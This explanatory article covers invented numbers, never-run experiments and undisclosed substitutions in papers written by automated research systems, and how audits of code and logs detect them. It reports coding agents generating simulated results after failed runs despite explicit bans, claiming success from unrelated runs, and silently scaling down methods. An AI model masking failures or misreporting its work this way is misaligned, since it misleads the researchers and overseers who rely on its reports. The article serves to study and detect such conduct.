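# Invented numbers and never-run experiments in papers written by automated research systems

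## What counts as an invented number or a never-run experiment?

An AI scientist system is software that uses language models to carry out research, from the idea to the finished paper, with little or no human help. Most of these systems work on machine learning, where an experiment is a computer program, so the software can write it, run it and read the output without a laboratory. The Tokyo company Sakana AI released one of the best known, The AI Scientist, in 2024. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) reports that reviewers for a workshop at a leading machine learning conference scored one of the system's manuscripts above the average acceptance threshold.

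Two decades ago, before language models could do research, a "Robot Scientist" that studied yeast genes logged its hypotheses and their origins in machine-readable form. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Autonomous Research Agents* that this made each claim auditable by construction. Newer systems write prose that usually doesn't link a number to the run behind it. Independent checks of such papers against their code and logs have found numbers that no run produced, experiments that never ran, and methods that the code does not contain.

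### The pipeline and the files it leaves

The AI Scientist is a convenient example for explaining the stages because Lu and colleagues describe each one in detail. One of its two versions starts from a working program that people supply, and the other writes its code from scratch.

The system first prompts a language model for research directions and searches the literature to remove any that are too similar to published work. It records a title, a hypothesis and a plan of experiments for each idea it keeps, then passes the plan to the coding stage. Although nothing has run yet, the plan already describes the experiments in much the same terms as the paper will. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) observed in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* that the methods in the system's final papers generally match this early record. This is a problem if the code departs from the plan, because the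 paper may then describe experiments that were never run.

A coding agent, meaning a language model that writes files, runs commands and reacts to the output, turns the plan into scripts and runs them. In the version with supplied code, when a script crashes, the system returns it to the coding agent with the error log. The agent gets up to four further attempts at each experiment and two hours per run. The from-scratch version builds a branching tree of attempts and stores the plan, script, any error trace, running time, measured metrics and figure paths for each one. This stage produces most of the evidence that an auditor will later need. The script specifies a computation, the log records whether and how it ran, and the results file contains the resulting values.

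By now the system may have made dozens of attempts, and only a few need to appear in the paper. The from-scratch version builds a first prototype, tunes its settings, runs the main experiments and then does ablations (runs that remove one component to see what it contributed). After each step, a language model picks the most promising attempt as the starting point for the next, and the others stay in the records. Luo and colleagues found that in both this system and Agent Laboratory, another open-source system, the component that picks attempts has access to scores on the test set, the data that researchers hold back for one final evaluation.

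The system then writes the paper by filling in a blank conference template, using the saved plots and the notes it made after each experiment in the style of a lab journal. A language model may therefore have copied a number in a results table twice, first from a results file into a note and then from the note into the table. Finally, an automated reviewer scores the paper and recommends acceptance or rejection. The reviewer receives the PDF but not the code or the logs.

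Some newer set-ups drop the separate stages. In the benchmark from *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026), a single coding agent receives a published paper, its code and data, and a direction for a follow-up study. It does everything in one workspace and submits a paper, code and execution logs. The organizers tell it in advance that every number in the paper must trace to an entry in the logs. The code, configuration files, execution logs and result files that a run leaves behind besides the paper are called *artifacts*.

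### One table cell and what may lie behind it

An *unsupported result* is a reported result that the artifacts do not support, whatever the cause. A hypothetical example helps to distinguish the causes, which vary widely. A paper proposes a new way to train an image classifier and describes a test on a public collection of bird photographs. One cell of its results table reads "accuracy 0.87", meaning that the classifier named 87 percent of the test photographs correctly. An auditor who opens the artifacts might find any of the following.

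| What lies behind "accuracy 0.87" | The code | The logs and result files |
|---|---|---|
| Honest result | Trains the classifier as described and scores it on the test photographs | The log ends with a test accuracy of 0.8714, and the results file gives the same value for this method |
| Invented number | Looks fine | The log ends with 0.71, and no file holds a value that rounds to 0.87 |
| Never-run experiment | Contains an error | The log stops at the error message, before any accuracy appears |
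| Simulated stand-in | Sets the accuracy to 0.87, draws it at random, or generates fake photographs | The log and the results file both show 0.87 |
| Misattributed number | Looks fine | 0.87 is the accuracy on the training photographs; on the test photographs it is 0.79 |
| Best of twenty runs | Repeats the training with twenty random starting points | Twenty logs range from 0.75 to 0.87, and the paper mentions one |
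| Paper-code mismatch | Trains the classifier in the ordinary way, without the new method | A genuine run gave 0.8714 |
| Unverifiable claim | Looks fine, but the photographs are missing | No log survives |

A *fabricated result* is an unsupported result that the work described never produced. The invented number is the plainest case. In one paper that Chen, Zhao and colleagues examined for *FABSCORE*, a table gave an effect of about 10 percentage points where the results file recorded 2.2, and no file supported the larger value. A *never-run experiment* is one that the paper describes as done although nobody executed it, or although it crashed before giving a result. (Chen and colleagues themselves use "fabrication" more widely, for any conflict between a paper and its code or results.)

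A *simulated stand-in* is a hardcoded value, a random draw or a mock dataset used in place of a real measurement or real data. It is also a fabricated result, and it is easy to miss because the log matches the paper. Another paper in the same collection defined its success rate as the share of episodes in which the task reached its goal in time, and reported 85.5 percent, plus or minus 4.5. Its evaluation script set a base rate of 0.85 and drew random values to simulate the measurement.

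A *misattributed number* is a value that some run produced but that the paper reports for a different experiment, metric, model or run. A search for the digits will not catch this. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes a paper that reports 0.1000 as one model's result. The value occurs 24 times in the agent's files, and the closest match is a configuration setting. Human annotators judged that the number came from the wrong source.

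*Selective reporting* means showing only the best of many real runs without saying so. The reported number is true of one run, but the artifacts don't support the impression that the method usually does this well. For example, if the scores of twenty runs follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.81 and a standard deviation of 0.03, the best score will on average be about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, or close to 0.87, so repetition alone adds about six points to the reported result.

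The last kind is the *paper-code mismatch*, a difference between the method or settings that the paper describes and what the code does. Code can be named after a method it doesn't implement, so *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) instructs graders to read the algorithm and ignore its label, and lists typical traps. One involves MC-dropout, a technique that estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of a network while it makes predictions. In this trap, the code disables the random switching during prediction.

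### Why the paper alone cannot settle it

The same four characters appear in the same cell in all eight histories. A careful reader can catch a paper that contradicts itself or reports an arithmetically impossible value, but a paper with any of these histories need not do either. *RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026) similarly points out that violations often occur in runs whose outcome looks successful, so an auditor has no visible failure to work backward from.

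Luo and colleagues measured how much logs and code help a language model spot four kinds of methodological flaw in projects by AI scientist systems. Half of the projects had the flaw in question. The model was right 51 percent of the time from the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74 percent of the time with logs and code. Only one of the four flaws, selective reporting, is on the list above, and its figures were 53.5 and 70 percent. The researchers had planted some of the other flaws by hand, so the experiment is better evidence that logs and code help than of exactly how much they help.

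The log of the bird experiment can show that a run took place and ended at 0.87, but only the code can show that 0.87 is an accuracy. The grading rules in *RECLAIM* (2026), a test of whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine learning papers, therefore do not count a printed number as verified.

Running the code again is a stronger check than reading an old log, but Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Text* that it cannot establish that the code is the method in the paper. They also argue that inspection cannot establish whether the current code produced the reported numbers. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Mishra and colleagues (2026) describe a submission whose paper reported a score of 3,311. Fresh runs averaged 3,214, about 3 percent lower, yet the code implemented none of the techniques that the paper described.

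Often the artifacts are too incomplete to confirm or refute a reported result, which makes it an *unverifiable claim*. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues surveyed, 83 percent came with released code, but only 38 percent came with the random seeds or execution traces that a reader needs to reproduce a run. Missing artifacts can also make a result look false. Shen and colleagues tried to reproduce an image-quality score of 32.24 and got 30.66, then discovered that a file of trained model weights was actually a web page saved under the wrong name. They recorded the case as blocked, not as a mismatch. Alfaqeeh and colleagues are similarly cautious about numbers that they cannot find in any file, since an agent may have computed a value and never saved it.

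### Weak results, open failures and intent

None of these terms describes the quality of the research. If the bird classifier had scored 0.52 after training on too few photographs, and the paper had reported 0.52, the result would be weak but fully supported. Alfaqeeh and colleagues say of their own checks that a number traced to the right file may still come from a scientifically unsound experiment. Lee and colleagues grade integrity separately from whether the submission is complete and whether it meets the standard of the scientist who set the problem.

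A failure that the paper reports is not an unsupported result either. If the paper reports that training crashed and leaves the table cell empty, it matches the log. Such reports can even succeed. The manuscript that did well in The AI Scientist's workshop trial reported a negative result, at a workshop that invites such results.

The definitions are based on the record, regardless of intent. Shen and colleagues apply theirs whether or not an agent introduced the inconsistency on purpose, and they list planning errors, failed executions, half-finished implementations and hallucinated results among the innocent causes. A log that stops at an error message looks the same whatever the cause. "Fabricated" and "invented" therefore describe a number's origin, or its lack of one, and do not imply deceit.

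### Counting by result and by paper

Studies express the frequency of unsupported results in two ways. The *claim-level rate* is the share of single reported results that are unsupported. The *paper-level rate* is the share of papers with at least one such result. Take ten papers with 50 results each, and 50 unsupported results among the 500:

- All 50 in one paper: claim-level rate 50/500 = 10 percent, paper-level rate 1/10 = 10 percent.
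- Five in each paper: claim-level rate 50/500 = 10 percent, paper-level rate 10/10 = 100 percent.

The paper-level rate, the share of papers with at least one unsupported result, is higher when papers report more results. If each result had an independent chance *p* of being unsupported, a paper with *n* results would contain at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 2 percent, that is 18 percent with ten results and 64 percent with fifty. The formula usually overstates the effect because real errors cluster. For example, one mock dataset can make a whole table unsupported.

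Studies also differ in what they count as a result. Chen and colleagues count the numerical results in tables and results sections, plus each figure as one claim. Alfaqeeh and colleagues leave out whole numbers, most of which are counts or years. Lee and colleagues assess whole submissions rather than individual numbers. A submission fails their integrity check if it misses a single criterion, and some criteria concern the code. The claim-level rate also depends on whether unverifiable claims are included in the total. If 10 of 100 results are unsupported and 40 are unverifiable, the rate is 10 percent of all reported results, or 17 percent of the 60 that could be checked.

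## What did the first independent tests of an AI scientist find?

When Sakana AI released The AI Scientist in August 2024, it said a full paper cost about $15 to produce and acknowledged "occasional flaws". Most of the attention the system received came from people who had not run it. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, observed that its most enthusiastic reviewers relied on the company's own information, while users in online forums reported technical problems. They knew of no comprehensive independent assessment based on running the system, so they carried one out. The work grew out of a sabbatical visit by Beel in October 2024, according to *Assessing the AI Scientist*, a page by WING, Kan's research group in Singapore.

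### What the developers had already disclosed

The developers had described many of the system's errors themselves. In *The AI Scientist*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) ran the system in three areas of machine learning with four language models, generating about fifty ideas per run. They supplied a working program, or template, for each area, and the coding agent ran up to five experiments for each idea.

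Lu and colleagues' most relevant disclosure is that their system sometimes invented an entire table of ablations when it had not run the experiments. An early version of the writing prompt had told it always to include confidence intervals and ablation studies. They called the problem rare and wrote that they had resolved it by telling the system to include only results it had directly observed. Sakana AI did not mention the invented tables in its announcement, although it did warn of incorrect implementations, unfair comparisons and errors in evaluating results.

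Smaller inventions remained after the fix. The developers closely examined one paper about a diffusion model (a type of generative model) with two processing branches. Its main results matched the logs, correctly rounded to three decimal places. But it named V100 graphics processors as the hardware, when the real ones were H100s. The system had no information about which were used. The paper also correctly reported a change from 0.090 to 0.093 but called it a "3.3% improvement", although lower is better on that measure.

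Two other papers that the developers highlighted had worse problems. One contained a hallucinated plot. The other proposed a way for a language model to learn writing styles, but the style labels used in training appeared to be random, and the paper did not explain where they came from.

The 2026 paper is, if anything, less reassuring about invented material than the 2024 one. In the main text in *Nature*, Lu and colleagues list "many types of hallucinations" among the common failures and give inaccurate citations as the example. In the supplement, they write that the system "occasionally hallucinates entire results or experimental details", in a list of failures covering both the version given code and the version that writes its own. They describe the problem of invented ablation tables as mitigated, whereas the 2024 paper called it resolved. Neither paper gives a count of hallucinations.

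The supplement also reports a fault in the manuscript that scored above the workshop's acceptance threshold. The code drew training and test examples at random from the same generator without checking for duplicates, and about 57 percent of the test set also appeared in the training set. The reported accuracies came from real runs, but with that much overlap they partly measured memorization, while the paper was about generalization to new cases. The developers had selected the manuscript by hand, and one criterion was that the code correctly implemented the idea.

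### Twelve experiments on film ratings

The system needed a template, although Beel and colleagues had expected to give it only a prompt. Baumgart, a third-year computer science student, spent about 15 hours writing one. The template trained a recommender system, a program that predicts what a user will like, on MovieLens-100k, a public collection of 100,000 film ratings. It scored predictions by root-mean-square error (RMSE), which measures how far they fall from the real ratings, so lower is better. The research goal was to make recommender systems use less energy. The system used the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o as its language model.

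The researchers gave the system two sample ideas, and it generated ten more. It labelled all twelve as novel, including established techniques such as micro-batching, in which a model learns from small groups of examples at a time.

Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. The agent often cycled through flawed versions of the same code until it ran out of attempts. None of the five led to a manuscript, so these failures didn't put never-run experiments into papers. The failure rate was similar in the developers' own 2024 runs with GPT-4o, where the agent completed experiments for 69 of the 136 ideas that passed the novelty check.

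Some of the experiments that did run were misleading. One supplied idea was e-fold cross-validation. Cross-validation estimates how well a model will perform on new data by dividing a dataset into parts, or folds, and testing on each in turn. The standard k-fold method fixes the number of folds in advance, and e-fold adjusts it to save energy. The plan was to try *e* = 2, 3, 4 and 5, but the code kept *e* at 2. The system also did not run k-fold for comparison.

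The results nevertheless made e-fold look better than k-fold. Beel and colleagues call this impossible, because e-fold's design lets it save energy but not improve performance. Beel and Baumgart had both published on the method, so they were well placed to notice. It is unclear from the evaluation whether the manuscript reported separate results for 3, 4 and 5 folds. If it did, those results came from experiments that were never run.

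The comparison may be missing because of the standard prompt, which Lu and colleagues print in their 2026 supplement. According to this prompt, the baseline results are already there and the coding agent need not run the baseline again. That is sensible when the idea being tested is a change to the model, but the old baseline is no longer the right comparison when the idea is a new way of splitting the data.

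In another case, the system claimed to have developed an energy-efficient algorithm. Its evidence was a better RMSE and a drop in training time from 116 to 115 seconds, but memory use had increased. The manuscript did not discuss whether a time saving of under 1 percent was statistically or practically significant, or why an algorithm designed to save energy should also make better predictions. All of these numbers may be genuine, but they do not support the claim that the algorithm is energy-efficient.

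### Wrong numbers in four of seven manuscripts

The seven completed experiments each produced a manuscript of six to eight pages. Beel and colleagues report that four of the seven manuscripts contained "incorrect or hallucinated numerical results", with discrepancies in performance metrics and in hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training.

This is the closest the evaluation comes to a paper-level rate of fabricated results, and I would not lean on it heavily.

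The share of papers with a fabricated result could be lower than 57 percent, because the evaluation does not separate invented figures from other errors. A manuscript could be among the four because it reported a score that no run produced or because it copied a setting from the wrong run. In the abstract, the researchers mention hallucinated numbers in "several manuscripts", so they judged at least some of the errors to be inventions. The evaluation does not list or count the wrong figures, or describe how the researchers compared the manuscripts with the logs.

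Beel and colleagues tested the system after its developers had instructed it to report only observed results. The instruction may have stopped the invented ablation tables, but the manuscripts still contained false numbers.

Other defects were visible in the manuscripts themselves. Four had structural faults such as missing figures, repeated material or unfinished sections, and one of these contained the placeholder "Conclusions Here". It is unclear from the evaluation whether these were the same four manuscripts that had wrong numbers. The median manuscript cited five works, and only five of the 34 references across all seven manuscripts dated from 2020 or later.

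The system's automated reviewer recommended rejecting all seven manuscripts, but this is weak evidence that it can detect bad results. It criticized the use of a single small dataset but missed the flawed experimental results. When Beel and colleagues gave it ten human-written papers, it rejected nine, including four of the five that human reviewers had accepted.

The exercise took $42 in model fees, or $6 per manuscript, and about 25 hours of human work after installation. Beel and colleagues compared the output to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline. They still considered the system a significant step forward, given its speed and price.

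### A student repeats the test

A follow-up, Papoyan's *AI Scientist in Practice*, came out of a machine learning course at the University of Siegen, where Beel teaches, in July 2025. It used the same version of GPT-4o, the same film ratings and the same energy-saving goal, but asked for five new ideas instead of ten. Three of eight experiments failed, and the other five led to papers.

| | Lu and colleagues, 2024 runs with GPT-4o | Beel and colleagues | Papoyan |
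|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas taken to experiments | 136 | 12 | 8 |
| Experiments that failed | 67 (49%) | 5 (42%) | 3 (38%) |
| Finished papers | 45 | 7 | 5 |
| Papers with incorrect or hallucinated numbers | No count | 4 (57%) | No count |

The failure rate therefore stayed about the same, as far as such small numbers can show. Several other faults recurred. The system labelled four of the five new ideas as novel, although all five were already known. The papers had four to seven citations each, and several contained empty frames with a file name where a plot should have been.

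Papoyan does not report a rate of invented numbers, so it is unknown whether the earlier rate held up. The plan included checking the numbers in each abstract against the paper's own tables, but the results section gives no outcome for that check. Even with an outcome, the check would have shown only whether each paper was consistent with itself.

Papoyan mostly summarizes the papers' findings without checking them against the logs. For example, one paper reported that a new rule for stopping training early reduced energy use. Papoyan did not monitor power consumption during the runs, so the follow-up has no independent measurement to check that claim.

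Papoyan also found that the agent changed its code by at most 0.3 percent between iterations, and contrasted this with the 8 percent that Beel and colleagues had reported. The difference is partly due to how Beel and colleagues summarized their data. Their abstract gives 8 percent as the average for each iteration, but their detailed figures show it only for the first. Later iterations added between 21 and 118 characters on average to a program of more than 6,000 characters.

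### Small samples, old models and later systems

Seven manuscripts are too few to establish a rate. Even in a random sample, four out of seven would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 18 to 90 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval). These seven were not a random sample, since they all came from one template, one dataset and one language model, and a single quirk in the template could have affected several of them. The follow-up has the same limitations, although its set of ideas was not exactly the same. A later audit of 30 papers by The AI Scientist gives a firmer basis for estimating how often it invents results.

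The model, GPT-4o, is also old. It dates from May 2024, and even then Lu and colleagues judged that Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote better papers in the same system. In 2026, Lu and colleagues reported that paper quality rose steadily with newer models. However, those quality scores came from the automated reviewer, which does not see the code or logs, so they cannot show whether the numbers in the papers became more reliable. The rates from these first tests are best treated as historical figures, not as estimates for current systems.

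The version of The AI Scientist that writes its own code still made the same kinds of error, including hallucinated details and faulty implementations. Its way of choosing among many runs created a further risk, which Luo and colleagues tested separately. *MLR-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for research agents, analyzes hallucinations in papers by this version and by another system, MLR-Agent, and lists incorrect citations and mathematical errors among the frequent types.

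The closest parallel comes from work with Agent Laboratory in *AgentRxiv* (2025), which describes a way for such agents to share their papers. The researchers call hallucination arguably the most prevalent challenge they faced. When they simply asked Agent Laboratory to improve performance on a mathematics benchmark, some of its papers reported results that did not match the experiment. In some of these cases, the agent wrote the paper after its code had crashed and it had used up its attempts to fix it. The AI Scientist produced no paper after such a failure in the Siegen tests.

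## What do coding agents do when an experiment cannot be run as planned?

Some AI scientist systems give a coding agent a task, a computer and a list of files to deliver, and let the agent decide how to do the work. If an experiment fails, the agent can write different code that produces the expected files without doing what the plan describes.

### From a blocked run to a results table

In the hypothetical bird classifier example, a language model planned the experiment before any code ran, so nobody has checked whether the photographs are still online, whether the classifier fits in the graphics card's memory or whether training will finish in the time allowed.

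Suppose the download fails. The agent reads the error message, tries another address and installs a different version of the download tool. After several of these ordinary repairs fail, it makes a different kind of change. It adds a fallback that, if the photographs are unavailable, generates images in which each species has its own color, so even a poor classifier can tell them apart. A cruder fallback skips the training and draws an accuracy at random from a plausible range.

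The program now returns exit code 0, the standard signal that it finished without an error. It writes a results file with the expected name and fields, including an accuracy of 0.87, and a second script turns the file into a chart. The only trace of the missing photographs may be a branch in the code and one line in a long log.

The writing stage then combines this number with the original plan. The writing prompt in *MLR-Bench*, for example, contains the research idea, the proposal and a summary of the results. In the bird example, the proposal describes real photographs and the summary gives 0.87. Unless the summary mentions that the images were generated, the writing model will naturally report 87 percent accuracy on real photographs, which is a fabricated result even though the writing model invented nothing itself.

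A shortage of memory or time leads to a milder problem. The agent may train on a fraction of the data or stop after a few passes, which gives a real measurement of a different experiment. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that runs out of memory and shrinks its images from 256 by 256 pixels to 64 by 64. It could have saved memory and kept the planned image size by processing fewer images at a time and adding up the adjustments to the model over several batches.

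*Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents on general programming tasks, found claims of success backed by fake evidence in 26 percent of failed runs. The failure came first and led to the fabrication. Most failed runs continued long after the agent had lost any chance of success, so it had plenty of time to produce something that looked finished.

### Eight tasks out of ten

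The best-known figure on fabricated experiments comes from *MLR-Bench*, which collected 201 tasks from workshops at three leading machine learning conferences over three years. In each task, the agent receives a workshop's overview and topics and has to find its own research question.

The researchers split the work into four stages and tested different models at each.

| Stage | Tasks | What they tested |
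|---|---|---|
| Idea | 201 | Six language models |
| Proposal | 201 | The same six models |
| Experiment | 10 | Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Paper | 10 | o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Claude 3.7 Sonnet |

They also ran the whole process on the same ten tasks, with each of the three writing models in turn handling everything except the experiments. They had picked these tasks by hand to keep the experiments manageable. All ten came from 2025 workshops, and most were about the trustworthiness of AI.

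In eight of the ten Claude Code tasks, the reported results were based on synthesized or placeholder data instead of an actual experiment. This is the source of the widely quoted "80%". The abstract attributes the figure to "current coding agents", but it covers only one agent, with one model from early 2025, on ten selected tasks. The figure comes from the benchmark's LLM judge, a pair of language models with access to the code and logs. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research benchmarks, also gives the result as eight of ten Claude Code tasks.

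In a 2025 conference presentation of *MLR-Bench*, the researchers added a second coding agent, OpenAI's Codex. They found that it ran experiments reliably but could not design novel ones, and concluded that neither agent could yet produce solid results. The presentation gives no count of fabricated results for Codex.

*MLR-Bench* traced one case through the logs. The agent's paper reported values of R², the share of variation in an outcome that a model's predictions account for (1 is perfect). A human reviewer thought the values were unrealistic, and the LLM judge concluded from the code that the results were invalid. The execution log showed that the agent had failed to run the experiment and had then generated simulated results. *MLR-Bench* reports that such cases often began with a runtime error or a missing software dependency. Human reviewers caught some of them from the paper alone,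 and the LLM judge caught more with the code and logs.

The agent did this although its prompt included the line "Do not use synthetic results or generate any fake data". The prompt also required it to debug the script "until it can run successfully without any errors", compare the new method with existing ones and make sure that the figures contained data points. It allowed a smaller subset when a dataset was too large, but gave no instructions for an experiment that could not run at all. If the agent had stopped and reported the failure, it would have obeyed the ban on fake data but left most of the other requirements unmet.

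The researchers suspect that Claude Code prioritizes complete-looking, error-free output and has learned to get around obstacles by generating plausible results. They didn't test this, but one way would be to repeat the ten tasks with a prompt that accepts "the experiment could not be run" as an answer.

A second analysis covered finished papers on the same ten tasks by two systems: the benchmark's own MLR-Agent, which used Claude Code for the experiments, and the version of The AI Scientist that writes its own code. Two language models looked for faked results and for methods that the papers described but the code did not implement. Human annotators then checked the evidence for the problems the models had flagged. Each problem appeared in more than half of the tasks for both systems, and in almost all of the papers by The AI Scientist. These counts probably leave out any problem that both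 models missed.

The researchers suggest that some of the trouble starts with ideas that the agent cannot carry out. The first-stage scores fit this explanation, as the judges gave the six models' ideas about 9 out of 10 for consistency with the task but only 6.7 to 7.1 for feasibility. The pipeline did not check whether an idea was practical before passing it to the coding agent.

### Thirty attempts to reproduce known methods

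The *MLR-Bench* agents were pursuing new ideas, so they had no known results to compare theirs with. Yu and colleagues instead had an agent try to reproduce 30 well-known methods in 12 areas of machine learning. They wrote a specification for each method that listed the original paper's claims, datasets, comparison methods, expected values and computing budget. Their framework, ABE-Ralph, guided the agent through the work and then checked the numbers, the logic of the experiment and the structure of the code.

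Thirteen runs passed all the checks. The other 17 had at least one of five kinds of problem, and most had more than one.

| Class | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete execution | 16 | For DDIM, a fast way to generate images, the agent finished 4 of 12 planned conditions |
| Silent protocol degradation | 6 | For PEGASUS, a text summarizer, the agent trained a new model on 50,000 samples for three passes instead of starting from the pretrained one |
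| Method integrity collapse | 5 | For RAG, which finds documents and writes an answer from them, the agent replaced the part that writes the answer with a lookup of matching text |
| Scale-driven conclusion inversion | 4 | A Vision Transformer, an image classifier that depends on large-scale pretraining, lost to older networks when the agent trained it on a small dataset |
| Quantitative key mismatch | 2 | For GraphSAGE, a method for analyzing networks, the results file used "acc" where the checker expected "accuracy" |

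The agent replicating PEGASUS couldn't download the pretrained model, so it trained one from scratch on limited data. The result scored 32 percent below BERT and 55 percent below BART, two other language models, although the original paper had reported that PEGASUS was the best. Those scores may be accurate, but they come from a barely trained PEGASUS, so they provide little evidence about the original claim.

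The RAG example is less certain because Yu and colleagues describe it in two ways. In the main text, they write that the answer-writing component failed and the agent substituted a text lookup. In the case notes, they write that the document search failed and the answer-writing component relied on what it had memorized. It got 1.8 percent of answers exactly right, compared with 42.1 percent when the search worked. On either account, the run did not test the full method.

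The clearest false report concerns PPO, a method for training software by trial and error. The agent had to show that PPO could control simulated robots in three environments, a task called continuous control because the software chooses forces from a continuous range. All nine runs crashed. The agent did get results on CartPole, a simple exercise in which the software balances a pole by pushing a cart left or right, and its report claimed success at continuous control from those results alone. The agent also had no data for the two older methods it was meant to compare with PPO. An auditor who checked only the CartPole scores might have found them all correct and missed the false claim.

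The overall figure, 17 of 30 runs or 57 percent, is not a rate of fabrication, because it includes problems such as mislabeled results. Five of the 17 runs had only missing results or a labeling problem. In the other 12, the agent changed the method or the protocol, or drew a conclusion from too small an experiment. Some of those 12 are also debatable. Yu and colleagues count one run as a collapse of the method because unstable training wiped out an expected improvement, but if the agent reported this openly, it was an honest negative result.

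The design also allowed some reductions. The sample specification that Yu and colleagues print, for a text-search method, sets a budget of 18 hours on a laptop graphics card and permits smaller batches and fewer training passes. Other reductions, such as dropping a required training step, went beyond what the specification allowed.

The framework probably affected which problems occurred, because it searches for real datasets and blocks the creation of synthetic ones. That may be why Yu and colleagues found mostly unfinished or scaled-down experiments, while *MLR-Bench* found mostly synthetic or placeholder data. Yu and colleagues also gave Claude Code the same specifications without the framework. They report that it often bypassed parts of a network or lowered the image resolution to get the program to finish, but they give no figures.

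### Why a clean exit code proves little

Exit code 0 shows that a program ended without reporting an error, and a fallback is there to make the program end that way. Yu and colleagues state formally that a program can finish normally while violating a requirement that defines the experiment. The exit code does not show whether the program met those requirements. In their study, 93 percent of the runs executed robustly, but only 43 percent passed all the checks.

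Other benchmarks show a similar gap between programs that run and programs that solve the task. Zhang and colleagues cite ScienceAgentBench, which asks agents to write programs for 102 data-driven scientific tasks. In one configuration, 92.2 percent of Claude's programs ran validly but only 32.4 percent solved the task, even counting the best of three attempts. Most of the unsuccessful programs were probably honest mistakes, but the exit code doesn't show whether a program is correct, mistaken or fabricated.

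Tests that the agent writes for itself are not much better. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents add features to software in stages, when the agent's own tests passed at the end of a stage, the stage also passed the hidden tests only 52.7 percent of the time. After a failed stage, the figure dropped to 24.5 percent.

Even a number that matches the expected value can be misleading. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026) describes an agent that reproduced a published value almost exactly, but used a different subset of the data than the original study.

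Comparing the paper with the code and other artifacts catches some of what these simpler checks miss. Zhang and colleagues report conflicts in 16 percent of the assessments of required steps in one part of AstaBench, another set of tests for research agents. In these cases, the paper appeared to meet the requirement, but the code or other artifacts contradicted it.

### Masking a failure, or not disclosing a substitute

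*MLR-Bench* interprets the behavior as masking, in which the agent covers a failure with fabricated results. A more charitable interpretation is that the agent makes a reasonable substitution but fails to disclose it. Programmers often use generated data to check that their code works before the real data arrive, and researchers on a small budget often test a method at reduced scale. Neither practice is wrong if the paper mentions it.

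The agent may also have missed the problem. In *FeatureArc*, agents overlooked the earlier error in 94.9 percent of the stages that followed a failure. They did notice some failures, but in 321 of the 367 stages that ended with the agent's own tests failing, the agent dismissed the failure as unrelated or already present, usually without checking.

Four things in the logs would help to tell these explanations apart:

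- **The order of events.** If the agent read an error message and its next edit replaced the measurement with a random draw, it had the information that the experiment had failed. If the fallback was in the code from the start and took effect without a warning, the agent may not have known.
- **The content of the substitute.** A smaller sample of the real data still measures something. Code that assigns 0.87 to the new method and 0.79 to the old one measures nothing, and nobody needs that difference to check that a program works.
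- **Where the disclosure stops.** The coding agent may have written in its notes that the images were generated, and the writing model may have left this out. In that case the information was lost between two stages. If the notes describe generated images as real photographs after the agent saw the download fail, the coding agent misreported its own work.
- **What happened to the evidence.** Deleting an error log would normally look suspicious. In *MLR-Bench*, however, the prompt told the agent to keep its output minimal and not to save temporary or intermediate files, so a missing file proves little.

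The *MLR-Bench* prompt also told the agent to write its own experiment log. An auditor needs a record that the agent cannot edit, such as the commands and outputs that the surrounding system saves. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) summarizes work by Hasan and Biswas, who recommend tying an agent's status reports to command traces, code changes and checks of the computing environment.

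On the evidence so far, masking is the better description of at least the agent's behavior in the R² case. The agent generated results after a failed run, despite an explicit ban, and simulated scores cannot replace a measurement. The PPO report is similar, since success at CartPole could not support a claim about robots. Most of the other cases in *Beyond Execution* look more like substitutions. In those cases, it matters most whether the agent disclosed the change, but Yu and colleagues do not count how many of its reports did.

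Some evidence also suggests that agents can recognize when a task cannot be completed. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Claude Code and Codex received the code and data behind published studies. Ten of the 221 tasks concerned results that the agents could not reproduce from those materials, and both agents handled all ten correctly. Ten tasks is a small sample, and running existing code is easier than building an experiment from an idea. Still, the result suggests that some fabrication depends on whether the task lets an agent report that an experiment cannot be done.

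## How often do finished papers contain fabricated results?

The tests described so far used a single dataset or a few chosen tasks, so they are better evidence of how fabricated results arise than of how often they do. Estimating the frequency requires many finished papers from more than one source, along with their code. Chen and colleagues collected 144 such papers for FABSCORE. They found that 0.4 percent of the reported results from one source, and more than half from another, conflicted with the papers' artifacts.

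### How FABSCORE checks a paper

FABSCORE gives a paper and its code to a coding agent, Claude Code running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which works in four steps:

1. It lists the claims to check: every number in the tables, every figure, and any numerical result in the text of the results section that isn't already in a table. It skips settings such as the number of training passes, because researchers choose those and don't measure them.
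2. It reads the code, data and logs and looks for conflicts with each claim. Some claims get their verdict here.
3. It runs the relevant code for the claims that reading alone cannot settle.
4. It assigns each claim one of six verdicts.

The hypothetical bird classifier, with its reported accuracy of 0.87, can illustrate all six.

| Verdict | What the agent might find |
|---|---|
| Verified | The code matches the paper, and the log ends at 0.8714 |
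| Data fabrication | The paper names a public photo collection, but the code generates its own images |
| Experiment fabrication | The paper describes a new training method, but the code trains in the ordinary way |
| Result fabrication | Data and method match the paper, but the log ends at 0.71 |
| No code files | The repository contains no script or log for this experiment |
| Insufficient evidence | A results file contains 0.87, but no script that could have produced it |

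A claim that receives either of the last two verdicts counts as unverifiable. If a claim has several faults, the agent reports the one that comes earliest in the experiment, so a data problem outranks a faulty procedure, which outranks a wrong number.

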